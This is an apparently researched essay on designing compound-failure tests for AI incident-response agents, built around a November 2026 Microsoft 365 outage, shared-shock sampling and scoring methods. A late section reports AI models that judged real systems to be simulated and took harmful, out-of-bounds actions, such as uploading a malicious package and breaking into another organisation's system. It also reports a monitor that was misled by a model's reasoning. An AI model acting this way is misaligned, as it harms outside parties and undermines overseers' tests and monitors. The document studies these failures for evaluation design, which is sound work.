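Real outages combine faults in ways that a test writer might not think of, and mid-November 2026 supplied several. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, lists these:

| Date | Organisation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other Microsoft 365 services failed for nearly 24 hours in 74 countries and territories |
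| 13 November | Workday, which sells personnel software | An unintended link between its disaster recovery system and its live databases disrupted more than 10,000 companies |
| 13 November | FAA, the US aviation regulator | A telecommunications failure halted departures nationwide; airlines cancelled 12,462 flights |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots could not get final aircraft weights |
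| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug kept customers from logging in or moving money |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update disrupted iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store |

Many people online blamed AI agents. The US homeland security secretary suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing.

### Coincidence or a shared cause?

*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking, and the organisations gave very different causes for their outages. Figures from Downdetector, which collects users' reports of outages, are also consistent with coincidence. It received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but counted only three major outages over the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

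If major outages occur independently at a rate of five every 30 days, about one week in nine will have three or more. Even if all three outages happened that week, chance alone would produce such a week about six times a year. Kerravala's list is longer, apparently because it includes smaller outages, so it can't be compared with the typical five.

The organisations may still have faced a common pressure. AI models now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that companies are rushing to update old code, and experts told Walker this rush can cause more outages. AI also helps engineers write code faster than their colleagues can review it. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, said organisations were cutting out cross-checks and stress tests. Liz Fong-Jones of the monitoring company Honeycomb doubted that AI was to blame and called the outages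 cascading failures, a decades-old problem.

Both could be right. Hurried patching could make outages more frequent in general without explaining why several happened in one week. Hurried patching is a poor explanation for the Microsoft outage because the faulty change had gone through the company's gradual deployment process and had been running for more than three months. A test would represent hurried patching as a higher fault rate across all components, not as several components failing at once.

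### How the gateway failed

Connections to many Microsoft 365 services first pass through a gateway, a large group of servers that directs each request to the right service. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, traces the outage to a latent defect in the Windows software on the gateway servers used by Exchange Online, the company's email service. Three conditions exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the same gateway, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft says the three conditions together were within the normal operating range and would not have caused a disruption without the defect.

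Most of the detailed timings come from the preliminary report of 15 November, as summarised in buckleyPLANET's *What I'd take from last week's Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft installs a fix that contains the defect |
| 12 November, 1:07 a.m. | An automatic failover moves Teams onto Exchange's gateway |
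| Until 4:00 p.m. | Load rises; a few servers fail, and automatic repairs hide the problem |
| 4:03 p.m. | A monitor detects connection problems |
| 4:20 p.m. | The outage officially begins |
| 7:20 p.m. | Engineers realise that failed servers' traffic is overloading the rest |
| 13 November, 7:20 a.m. | Engineers begin installing a repair |
| 2:17 p.m. | Webmail is back to normal worldwide |
| 4:10 p.m. | The outage officially ends |

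The defect made tasks inside a Windows process wait for the same lock, which only one task can hold at a time. Under heavy load, this used up a server's processor time and memory until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more cores, but Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores.

Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic than usual (1 / 0.86). When a server stopped responding, the gateway sent its traffic to the others, which then hit the same defect. The failure spread across the gateway in less than two hours. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, and the rest would have needed to carry more than five times their normal share.

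Bulkheads, which are barriers between separate units of capacity, should have contained the failure. According to buckleyPLANET, they did not work because of a separate issue. Office Watch notes that the preliminary report did not explain this issue. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) also lists a failed containment system among the causes.

Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, and the automatic recovery system could not handle so many failures at once. Microsoft's usual ways of undoing a change did not work quickly on one that was months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code, then install it on groups of servers, sometimes more than half a region at a time. Teams and several other services could move to another gateway, but Exchange was too large to move.

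Microsoft's explanation changed as it learned more. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects the company's public statements, including one during the outage in which it blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade. In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated issue the day before, but in its final report it attributed the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. A tester who had copied the preliminary version might have added a broken component where there was only routine work. Office Watch wrote on 16 November that no email had been lost, but Microsoft disclosed in the final report that some messages never arrived (Slashdot, *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures*, 2026).

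### Mapping what the services share

To build a scenario from this outage, a tester first lists what each service and safeguard needs to work. The list should include software versions, maintenance jobs and traffic routes as well as machines. The tester then looks for anything that appears under more than one safeguard.

In the Microsoft outage, the gateway appears under both email and Teams. The July change appears under every gateway server, so the spare servers offered no protection against it. Automatic traffic redistribution depends on spare capacity on the remaining servers, which the maintenance and the extra traffic had both reduced.

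A tester could build the scenario with a small service instead of Microsoft's thousands of servers. The service has a mail program, a chat program and a gateway of seven servers. Taking one gateway server out for maintenance removes 14.3% of the gateway's capacity, close to the real figure. A healthy gateway server can handle 1,000 requests a second, but one with the defect stops responding above 600. Chat normally has its own gateway.

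| Traffic on the mail gateway | Requests per second | Per server, with seven | Per server, with six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, off-peak | 2,000 | 286 | 333 |
| Mail and chat, off-peak | 2,600 | 371 | 433 |
| Mail, peak | 2,800 | 400 | 467 |
| Mail and chat, peak | 3,700 | 529 | 617 |

Only the last combination exceeds 600. The busiest of the six servers stops responding, leaving each of the other five with 740 requests a second, and they fail too.

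The tester can add a second region with seven servers and off-peak traffic of 2,600 requests a second, or about 371 per server. The load stays at that level as long as the barrier between the regions works. If the barrier fails, all 3,700 requests a second from the first region arrive too, and the load rises to 900 per server. Healthy servers could handle that, but these have the defect and stop responding. The broken barrier therefore lets the original failure spread to the second region, although it did not cause that failure.

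The limit of 600 should come from a real defect in the gateway's code, such as a badly placed lock, so that the agent has something to find and repair.

### Order and timing

The defect is present from the start. The tester then takes a server out for maintenance, moves chat onto the mail gateway and raises the traffic to its peak. The order of these three steps affects the clues but not whether the servers fail, because in this small model only the final load matters for that. For example, if chat moves long before the peak, an agent that looks only at the last few minutes of records will miss the move.

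About 15 hours passed between the Teams failover and the outage. A test can shorten this to 15 minutes, but it should keep the early server failures that automatic repairs hid. For example, the tester can make one server stop responding and restart by sending it a brief burst of 650 requests a second. An agent that investigates the restart could find the defect before the peak.

The agent's starting time determines what the scenario tests. An agent that starts before the peak can prevent the outage by returning chat to its own gateway, while one that starts after the servers have failed has to recover the service under load. A tester can run both versions to see whether the agent is better at prevention or recovery.

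The tester should follow the NRC's advice on triggers and start the peak once chat has moved and traffic has settled, not at a fixed minute. If the agent prevents the failure, the tester should continue the scenario through the peak to check that the service stays up.

### Deciding what the agent can see

The agent might begin with an alert that users cannot open their mailboxes and a list of gateway servers failing their health checks. During the real outage, Microsoft said that failed health checks, not increased traffic, were making servers unavailable. The later reports showed that the failed checks were a symptom and that load was part of the cause. The agent should therefore be able to see each server's load and its health check results.

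For each fact the solution requires, the tester needs to decide where the agent can find it. In this scenario, the agent needs access to:

- the maintenance schedule, which shows the missing server
- the routing records, which show when chat moved
- the gateway's change history back to July
- the source code, or a record of which lock the tasks are waiting for

buckleyPLANET recommends reviewing at least 90 days of changes after a major incident, because a search of the last one or two weeks would have missed the July fix. The tester can make the same mistake possible by showing recent changes first and keeping the older ones on another page. The most recent earlier release should also contain the defect, so that simply going back one version does not repair it.

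The agent should not see the name of the original outage, because newer models may have read Microsoft's report in training and could recall the answer. Changing the names helps only a little if the sequence of events stays the same, so a tester should also vary the details. In one version the extra traffic might come from a file-sharing program, and in another the server might be missing because of a failed disk.

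### Adding a harmless distraction

A good distraction looks relevant but neither causes the outage nor makes it worse. In this scenario, the tester could install a minor update to the mail search program an hour before the peak. Recent changes are reasonable to suspect, and Microsoft's engineers paused all deployments during the outage as a precaution.

The tester should run the service with the update but without any of the conditions that cause the failure. If the service still slows down, the update is another fault, and the agent would be right to treat it as one. Undoing the update during the outage should also make no difference, apart from the time it takes.

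Wrong records are another realistic distraction. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, points out that the 10:05 GMT start time shown for the incident appears to be an error, since the service history lists 16:20. An engineer who trusted the earlier time could have spent a while looking for a cause in the wrong period. A test can include a wrong timestamp if another record allows the agent to correct it.

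### Can anyone solve it?

An engineer who did not build the scenario should try it with the agent's tools and time limit. If the engineer fails, the tester has to find out whether the problem was hard or a necessary clue was missing. Two or three engineers are better than one, because they may find different solutions.

An agent can restore the small service in at least three ways. It can move chat back to its own gateway and restart the six servers together, so that each handles 467 requests a second. It can end the maintenance early and restart all seven servers, so that each handles 529. Or it can remove the defect, after which any four servers can handle the full load at 925 each. The first two restore the service but leave the defect in place. The next section covers how to score them.

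All three repairs depend on restarting enough servers together, because a single restarted server would receive all 3,700 requests a second and fail again, even with the defect gone. If waiting requests increase mail traffic by half, six servers with the defect will each receive 700 requests a second after chat has moved, so the agent must hold back some traffic first. The tester should run each repair as a script to check that it works within the time limit.

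### Does each condition matter?

A scenario is a compound failure only if no single condition causes the whole outage. The small service has four conditions: the defect, the maintenance, the chat traffic and the peak. Each can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations.

Nine of these are enough for a basic check. The tester runs each condition alone, which should leave the service working. The tester then runs all four together, which should break it, and finally leaves out one condition at a time. If the service still fails without the chat traffic, for example, the chat traffic is only a distraction, and the tester should either increase the capacity or describe the scenario differently. Each run is worth repeating about five times because a live service behaves a little differently each time. At half an hour per run, the 45 runs take less than a day.

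Microsoft has in effect answered two of these questions for the real outage. The three conditions would have been harmless without the defect. A Microsoft executive said that the reduced capacity "had no impact on its own", according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). This statement does not establish whether the defect, Teams traffic and the peak would have been enough with every server available. Some servers were already failing before the peak, so the real limit was probably less sharp than the limit of 600 in the example.

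### Choosing among 6.6 million pairs

Running the same checks on every possible scenario would take too long. SREGym's 3,623 fault placements form about 6.6 million pairs and about 7.9 billion sets of three. At half an hour each, running every pair once on one test system would take about 374 years.

Random sampling helps only with common problems. If a tester runs 300 randomly chosen pairs and none of them causes a new kind of failure, there is good evidence that fewer than 1% of pairs do, but 1% is about 65,600 pairs.

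Many placements test nearly the same thing, such as a wrong port on one program or another. If a tester could sort the 3,623 placements into 60 groups with similar effects, there would be 1,830 pairs of groups, counting each group paired with itself. Twenty test systems could run one example of each pair in about two days. The map of shared dependencies is useful here too, because two faults are more likely to interact if they affect the same requests or if one disables a safeguard against the other. However, a tester may group two faults together without noticing an important difference between them.

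Replaying incidents avoids the need to search for combinations of failures to test, since each combination has already happened. It also preserves details that a test writer might leave out, such as automatic repairs that hide early failures. But companies publish detailed reports on few outages, mostly large ones, and those reports may be incomplete. Combinations that nearly caused an outage seldom become public. Replays can show whether an agent could have handled those incidents, but they are weak evidence of how often it would succeed in future ones.

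### Sampling with a shared shock

A tester can use a shared-shock model to generate new combinations of failures in realistic proportions. A shock is an event, such as a faulty update or a loss of power, that can disable several safeguards. It may disable only some of them, whereas the simple beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables all of them.

Suppose a service has three safeguards: a backup, an alarm and a limit on traffic. In any given incident, there is a 0.02 chance of a shock, which disables each safeguard with probability 0.5. Each safeguard also has a 0.01 chance of failing for its own reasons. During a shock, a safeguard therefore fails with probability

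1 − (0.5 × 0.99) = 0.505.

Averaged over incidents with and without a shock, the probability is

0.02 × 0.505 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0199.

If the three safeguards failed independently at this rate, all of them would fail together with probability 0.0199³, or about once in 127,000 incidents. With the shock included, the probability is

0.02 × 0.505³ + 0.98 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.00258,

or about once in 388 incidents. That is about 330 times as often.

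The difference also changes what a test set should contain:

| Safeguards that fail | Per 10,000 incidents, shared shock | Per 10,000 incidents, independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,533 | 9,415 |
| One | 362 | 573 |
| Two | 79 | 12 |
| Three | 26 | 0.08 |

Among incidents in which at least two safeguards fail, all three fail in about a quarter. A tester who wants 100 such scenarios should therefore include about 25 with three failures. If the safeguards failed independently, probably at most one of the 100 would have three. Drawing random numbers takes almost no compute, so the tester can simulate about 10,000 incidents and build only the 100 or so with at least two failures.

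In the model, a shock is responsible about 20% of the time when one safeguard has failed and about 96% of the time when exactly two have failed. An agent that finds two broken safeguards should therefore look for a shared cause before repairing them separately. It can find that cause only if the tester has put it into the scenario. For example, if a faulty update has disabled the backup and the alarm, the agent must be able to find the update, and the alarm should break again if the agent repairs it but leaves the update in place.

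The choice of probabilities is the weak point. If a shock disabled each safeguard with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, each safeguard would fail in 1.4% of incidents instead of 2%. A tester with few records could easily miss that difference, but the chance of all three failing together would drop by a factor of 14, to about once in 5,500 incidents. A tester should therefore try several plausible values and check whether the ranking of agents changes.

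### Searching for the worst case

A third approach is to search for the combination that does the most damage. Lineage-driven search works back from a successful result, while PowerAgentBench-SS gets its line-outage pairs by calculating every pair. In the small mail service, a search program could vary the amount of chat traffic, the number of servers under maintenance and the state of the barrier, then keep the combinations from which the service takes longest to recover.

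A search like this can find dangerous interactions that no one has recorded, but without limits it will produce absurd ones, such as taking six of seven servers out for maintenance at the peak. The tester has to set the limits, perhaps by allowing only maintenance that the company's own rules permit. An engineer should also check the worst cases the search finds, because they may depend on a quirk of the test copy that the real service does not have.

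A company that wants to know how often an agent will succeed should use the shared-shock sample. Worst cases belong in a separate set with a separate score, because the search for them excludes easier cases by design. Replayed incidents are most useful for checking whether the other two methods are missing something. If neither could have produced anything like the Microsoft outage, the list of faults or shared causes is probably incomplete.

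### When the agent's own systems fail

An agent needs telemetry (metrics, logs and traces), tools and a connection to its model, and all three can depend on the service that has failed. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Tsai, the Microsoft outage also disabled the Copilot AI tools and Defender security software, and administrators could not open their device-management dashboards. An agent that relied on these systems would have lost much of its evidence and some of its tools, and it could not have counted on email to ask for help.

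Earlier outages in 2026 affected each of the agent's dependencies. On 23 July, a faulty maintenance program removed network routes in the West US region of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026). The software company Messageware reports that what appears to be the same outage delayed Azure metrics in Datadog, a monitoring service, and disrupted connections to databases on MongoDB Cloud. At least 19 outside services had problems, and 16 still reported active incidents after Microsoft declared the region recovered. An agent could have been reading old metrics from Datadog even if its own connection was working.

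Messageware also mentions a May outage of the Azure service that provides OpenAI's models. Switching to another company's model may not help in such cases. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the same day, and attributes the outages to shared cloud infrastructure. A backup model needs to run on a different cloud, and the agent needs a route to it that does not pass through the failed cloud.

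The shared-shock model shows why average availability is misleading here. Suppose the agent replaces the traffic limit as the third safeguard, with the same probabilities. It is then unavailable in only 2% of incidents overall, but in about half of those where both the backup and the alarm have failed. A company that tests the agent only when its own systems are working would never see this.

A tester can run the mail scenario again with one of these problems added:

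- Metrics arrive ten minutes late. The agent sees six busy servers when all six have already stopped responding.
- The restart command travels through the failing gateway. Some commands time out, and the agent has to check which servers restarted before trying again.
- The model becomes unreachable for 15 minutes, after the agent has moved chat but before it has restarted the servers. When it returns, it should check whether anyone else has changed the service before continuing with its plan.

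Running these versions separately shows which loss the agent handles worst. A final version should put the telemetry, the tools and the connection to the model behind the failing gateway, so that one cause affects all three. Testers must keep their records and grading program off that gateway, or they may lose the evidence of what the agent did.

An agent without a model cannot decide to ask for help, so the company needs an ordinary program that pages a person when the agent's regular signal stops. That program should run on another cloud and network, and the tester should cut off the agent during a scenario to check that the page arrives.

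## Scoring decisions and reading the results

An agent can restore the small mail service without fixing the defect in the gateway's software, for example by moving chat to its own gateway. The agent deserves full credit for restoring the service, but the tester can give a separate mark for naming the defect and reporting it to someone who can fix it. An agent that moves chat and reports chat traffic as the whole cause leaves the company exposed to the same outage at a later peak.

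### What a pass or fail grade misses

Suppose the tester also breaks the barrier between the two regions and then grades two one-hour runs. In run 1, the agent deletes the waiting messages and keeps restarting servers, which fail again under the load. After 50 minutes the peak ends, the next restart works and both regions recover. In run 2, the tester has also disabled the restart command, so only an engineer on site can restart the servers. The agent closes the link to the second region before the servers there fail, keeps the waiting messages and pages an engineer.

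| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing conditions named, out of five | 1 | 4 |
| Irreversible steps | Deleted the waiting messages | None |
| Failed requests, compared with doing nothing | About 83% | About 59% |
| Engineer paged | Never | After 3 minutes |
| Service fully restored within the hour | Yes | No |
| Grade | Pass | Fail |

Most companies would rather have the second agent on call, because it did nearly everything its tools allowed, while the first got lucky with the timing.

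Clark and colleagues found that agents in SREGym repaired the service in 22% to 62% of the runs in which their diagnosis was wrong. For Claude Code, these repairs made up about a fifth of all successful ones. Asking for a second diagnosis at the end of the run would show whether an agent had worked out the cause by then or had repaired the service by luck.

Tests should include unwinnable cases because they occur in real outages, but scoring them requires a reference point. The tester can write a script that limits the damage as far as the tools allow, then score the agent by comparing its result with the script's.

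### Grading the diagnosis

Tian and colleagues give partial credit for each fault. In their formula, *a* is 1 if the agent links the right alerts to an incident, *b* is 1 if it names the faulty service and the file or setting responsible, and *c* is 1 if it repairs the fault in time. Otherwise each is 0. The fault earns

(*a* + *ab* + *abc*) / 3,

and the final score is the average over all faults, out of 100. An agent that links the alerts for two faults but locates and repairs only one of them scores 67. Attempting a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, halves the score.

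The results for each stage are more informative than the total score. The best of ten methods scored 41.3, but no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, and one scored 25.6 without locating any faults. The formula also gives no credit for a repair unless the agent has located the fault. This rules out lucky repairs, but it would also penalise an agent that sensibly moved chat before it knew about the defect. Scoring diagnosis and repair separately avoids both problems.

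An agent can also name the right service without understanding what happened. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 records of AI diagnosis. Even when agents had found the source of a fault, they found it harder to reconstruct how it had spread than to identify which services it had reached. The paper cites a similar gap in another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, where agents scored 76.0% for naming a correct service and 61.5% for following a verified path. Diagnosing a compound failure consists mostly of explaining how the fault developed and spread. For the mail service, a complete diagnosis explains that maintenance, chat and the peak together raised the load past the point where the defect stops a server.

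*Diviner* (2026) scores agents separately on identifying the exact cause, pointing to the right part of the system, and supporting each claim with evidence. The second score is useful when a person takes over, because an engineer who starts in the right place saves time even if the agent missed the exact cause.

### Did the agent check its instruments?

If an instrument may be wrong, the tester wants to know whether the agent checked it before relying on it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a fault-injection test can seem to measure this when it doesn't. The researchers injected false information into 1,191 runs in which agents handled customer service for a shop and an airline. In one type of fault, the agent tries to change a flight reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation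 again.

In the main analysis of this fault, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those 101 runs, the agent had already seen the unchanged reservation, so only these runs show agents trusting a tool despite evidence against it. In another 57, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation, and in the remaining 27 it saw it only after relying on the report, for instance by telling the customer that the flight had changed. These 84 runs show a different weakness, since the agents could have checked the reservation in time but didn't.

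The models differed greatly in how often they saw the evidence in time. GPT-5.6 Luna did in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did in none of its 30. When the researchers removed an interface cue to reread the reservation, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none. Testers should closely copy the wording of the real tools, because a small hint can change the result.

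In an outage test, the tester can record when the agent first saw a reading that contradicted the faulty instrument and when it first acted on the false reading. A program should record these times where possible, because the most accurate automated method in the study found the exact step of the first mistake in only 51% of cases. The tester should also score admitting a mistake separately from undoing it. In 26 of the 27 late cases, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end, but this does not show that it had corrected what it told the customer.

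### Irreversible steps, damage and calls for help

Restarting a database and clearing a cache may each have a 70% chance of fixing a problem, but the restart is far riskier. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and rates each action's reach across the system and its reversibility from 0 to 1. The restart scores 0.70 for reach and 0.25 for reversibility, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98.

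*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) combines reach *B* and reversibility *r* in one formula:

confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*),

where *B*max is the widest reach among the actions under consideration. With the ratings above, the restart scores 0.25 and clearing the cache 0.997. Actions below a chosen threshold go to a person for approval. A tester could use the formula to mark actions afterwards, but it has a weakness: a dangerous action scores better when an even wider one is on the list. Dai and colleagues avoid this by setting a separate limit for each kind of risk and rejecting any action that exceeds one of them.

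Some damage appears only after the service has recovered. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair lasted, and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up. These percentages cover different mixes of tasks, so the differences are only approximate. An AI reviewer also flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as risky. The rate is low, but one destructive command can ruin a run, so testers should also report how many runs contained one.

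Tian and colleagues measure harm to customers by counting requests that fail or take more than 2.5 seconds, then comparing the total with a run in which no agent acts. One agent design using Kimi K2.5 raised the harm to 150.5% of the no-action level, although it located about 40% of the faults. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same design lowered the harm to 93.5%.

Scoring should also cover the decision to call a person. Dai and colleagues treat this as a valid action, along with waiting for more evidence and doing nothing. Their system called a person in 36.5% of decisions, and its rate of failed or harmful repairs was 11.2%. Another method called a person in 49.5% of decisions but had a higher rate, 13.8%, so more calls do not guarantee fewer mistakes.

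The tester can set a deadline for paging an engineer in the same way as the limit for a critical task. If the mail queue will overflow after 15 minutes and an engineer needs 10 minutes to log in and act, a page after minute 5 is too late. The tester should also count unnecessary pages, because an agent could meet every deadline by paging someone about everything.

### Measuring the effect of combining faults

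Suppose an agent repairs fault A in 80% of runs and fault B in 70% when each occurs alone. If the repairs were independent, it would fix both in 56% of runs that contain both faults (0.8 × 0.7). If it fixes both in only 30%, the shortfall of 26 percentage points is the effect of compounding for that pair.

The comparison is fair only if the load, the tools and the location of each fault stay the same. Time is harder to match. If the agent has 30 minutes for one fault and 30 minutes for two, part of the shortfall may come from lack of time. The tester can also run the two faults together with a 60-minute limit to see how much.

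Two agents can have the same shortfall for different reasons:

| Result with both faults present | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs both | 30% | 30% |
| Repairs only A | 30% | 45% |
| Repairs only B | 15% | 25% |
| Repairs neither | 25% | 0% |

Agent 1 repairs A in 60% of runs and B in 45%, much less often than when each fault occurs alone. If the repairs were independent, it would repair both in 27% of runs, close to the actual 30%. The faults seem to make each other harder to diagnose or repair. Agent 2 repairs A in 75% of runs and B in 55%, so independent repairs would fix both in 41% of runs. It always repairs at least one fault but often misses the other, probably because it stops when the service improves. Agent 1 needs better ways to separate overlapping evidence, while agent 2 may only need to keep checking after its first repair.

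Tian and colleagues' results suggest that compounding has an effect but cannot isolate it. One agent took 16.7% of faults from detection to repair in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in runs with about 60. The researchers acknowledge that the shorter runs also differed in other ways, including how often the test invoked the agent.

To test whether a shared cause makes failures harder to repair, the tester compares two versions of a scenario. In one, a faulty update breaks both the backup and the alarm, and in the other, two unrelated mistakes break them in the same way. The tester first checks that agents repair the individual faults about equally often in both versions. If an agent then restores both components in 50% of runs with the shared cause and 40% of runs without it, the shared cause made the problem easier. This comparison measures only difficulty. It doesn't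 measure how often failures share a cause in real life, which affects how much weight each scenario should get.

### How many runs are enough?

An agent that never fails in 30 independent runs may still have a failure rate near 10%. At that rate, 30 successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). He et al. similarly give a range of 0% to 11% for the rate of events they never observed in 30 runs.

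Comparisons also need many runs. If the tester runs A alone, B alone and the pair 100 times each, the 26-point shortfall has a margin of error of about 13 points. With ten runs each, the margin is about 40 points, and the shortfall could be due to chance.

Thirty runs of one scenario are not 30 scenarios. They can show how reliably the agent handles that outage but say little about the next one. If a tester runs several scenarios *m* times each, for *n* runs in total, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent runs:

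*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *ρ* measures how similar the results of repeated runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Ten scenarios with three runs each and a *ρ* of 0.5 are equivalent to only 15 independent runs. With no failures in 15, the failure rate could still be about 18%. Gao and colleagues account for the similarity between repeated runs by calculating their error bars from the 12 task averages instead of all 36 attempts. They also caution that the error bars describe variation among those tasks, not uncertainty about infrastructure incidents in general.

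They also report the best of three attempts, but warn that this score does not measure how reliable an agent would be without supervision. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, but only about a 51% chance of succeeding all three times. In a live outage, a bad first attempt may make a second one harder.

A test made up mostly of severe cases also needs reweighting before its score says anything about normal operation. The shared-shock model produced 362 incidents with one failed safeguard, 79 with two and 26 with three. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80%, 50% and 20% of these, respectively. A test with equal numbers of each would give it 50%. Weighted by how often they occur, its score is

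(362 × 0.8 + 79 × 0.5 + 26 × 0.2) / 467 = 72%.

If the three kinds of incident cause 1, 5 and 50 hours of lost service, and the tester weights them by total hours, the score falls from 72% to 36%. A company should look at both scores, because the 72% estimates how often the agent would succeed and the 36% shows how it performs on the incidents that cause most of the harm.

Weighting a set of worst cases cannot produce a forecast if nobody knows how often those cases occur. The 41.3 from Tian and colleagues is not a forecast either, because they chose their fault schedule to stress agents, not to imitate a typical hour. The schedule kept about six faults active at once on average.

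### Scenarios that look staged

A test can also mislead if the agent behaves differently because it thinks the situation is not real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real, and uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

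Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In all of those runs, the model had said that something about the setting was fake. This time the model was right, so it is hard to know how the models would act if they thought the systems were real. Anthropic also does not know how often the conditions that led to these actions, such as an impossible task, arise in ordinary use.

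Applying this to outage tests is an inference. A small social network with artificial users may look staged, especially if something always breaks soon after the agent starts. An agent that thinks the customers are fake might restart databases more freely than it would at a real company. It might also be more careful because it expects to be graded, so the test could underestimate or overestimate how cautious the agent would be in real use.

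Agents may be particularly likely to suspect a test in compound scenarios, because these scenarios break their tools. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), the model GLM 5.2 found that the proxy it needed to fetch a file was broken. It reasoned that it was in a benchmark designed to see whether it would give up or invent data, and then tried methods outside the limits of its task. Real outages break tools too, so an agent that treats a broken tool as a sign of a test could become reckless during a real outage, when caution matters most.

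A tester can compare what the agent does in two versions of a scenario that differ only in how realistic they look, or let the agent propose actions during real incidents without permission to carry them out. The agent's own statements are weak evidence of what it believes. In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to think the real targets were part of a simulation, but it later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said. A model's reasoning can also mislead an AI grader. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the model's reasoning and about 50% without it.

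Agents in unwinnable scenarios also need a working way to stop. In one of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and during the run it broke into another organisation's system. In an outage test, the paging tool should therefore work unless its failure is part of the scenario, in which case the agent should have another way to stop safely.

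### Should an agent respond first?

Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that companies should send every alert to an agent first. Companies limit alerts because engineers' attention is scarce. Agents could watch far more signals, fix what they can, and page an engineer with the evidence when they get stuck. Tane is building a product, Polylane, based on this idea. According to its own account, *Claude on call*, Anthropic already uses an agent as first responder when software builds and tests fail. Such failures are usually less urgent than an outage that customers can see.

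A day later, Hochstein agreed in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (August 2026) that agents will probably fix many incidents, but disputed that they will always call for help when they should. Hochstein expects that agents will one day make a complex failure worse while trying to repair it. Engineers will then have to understand both the original problem and everything the agents changed, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

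Tane proposes a two-week trial in which the agent gets read-only access and posts its assessment of a company's noisiest alert before any engineer looks at it. The engineers then count how often they reach a conclusion that the agent missed. The trial is easy to run and safe, and a good result would support using agents to screen routine alerts. But a noisy alert is usually harmless when it goes off. If it goes off 40 times and only two of those are real problems, an agent that always answers "harmless" is right 95% of the time. The agent also takes no action, so the trial doesn't test whether it would make a problem worse.

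Good frequency-weighted scores would support Tane's case for routine incidents. To support it for complex ones, the agent would also have to page engineers in time and do little damage when a repair fails. A handover experiment could test Hochstein's warning. One group of engineers takes over after an agent tries and fails to repair a compound failure. A second group gets the same failure after the same delay, but with no changes by an agent. If the first group takes longer to restore the service, the agent's attempts have made the engineers' job harder. The tester can also check whether the engineers can stop the agent quickly.

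The closest existing evidence is Tian and colleagues' comparison of AI methods with taking no action. Five of the nine methods left customers worse off than doing nothing when they used Kimi K2.5, but only one did with GPT-5.6 Luna, and by less than 1%. The choice of model clearly matters. However, no engineers took over in these runs, and each figure averages only three runs, one per application, which is far too few to rule out the rare disaster that Hochstein expects.
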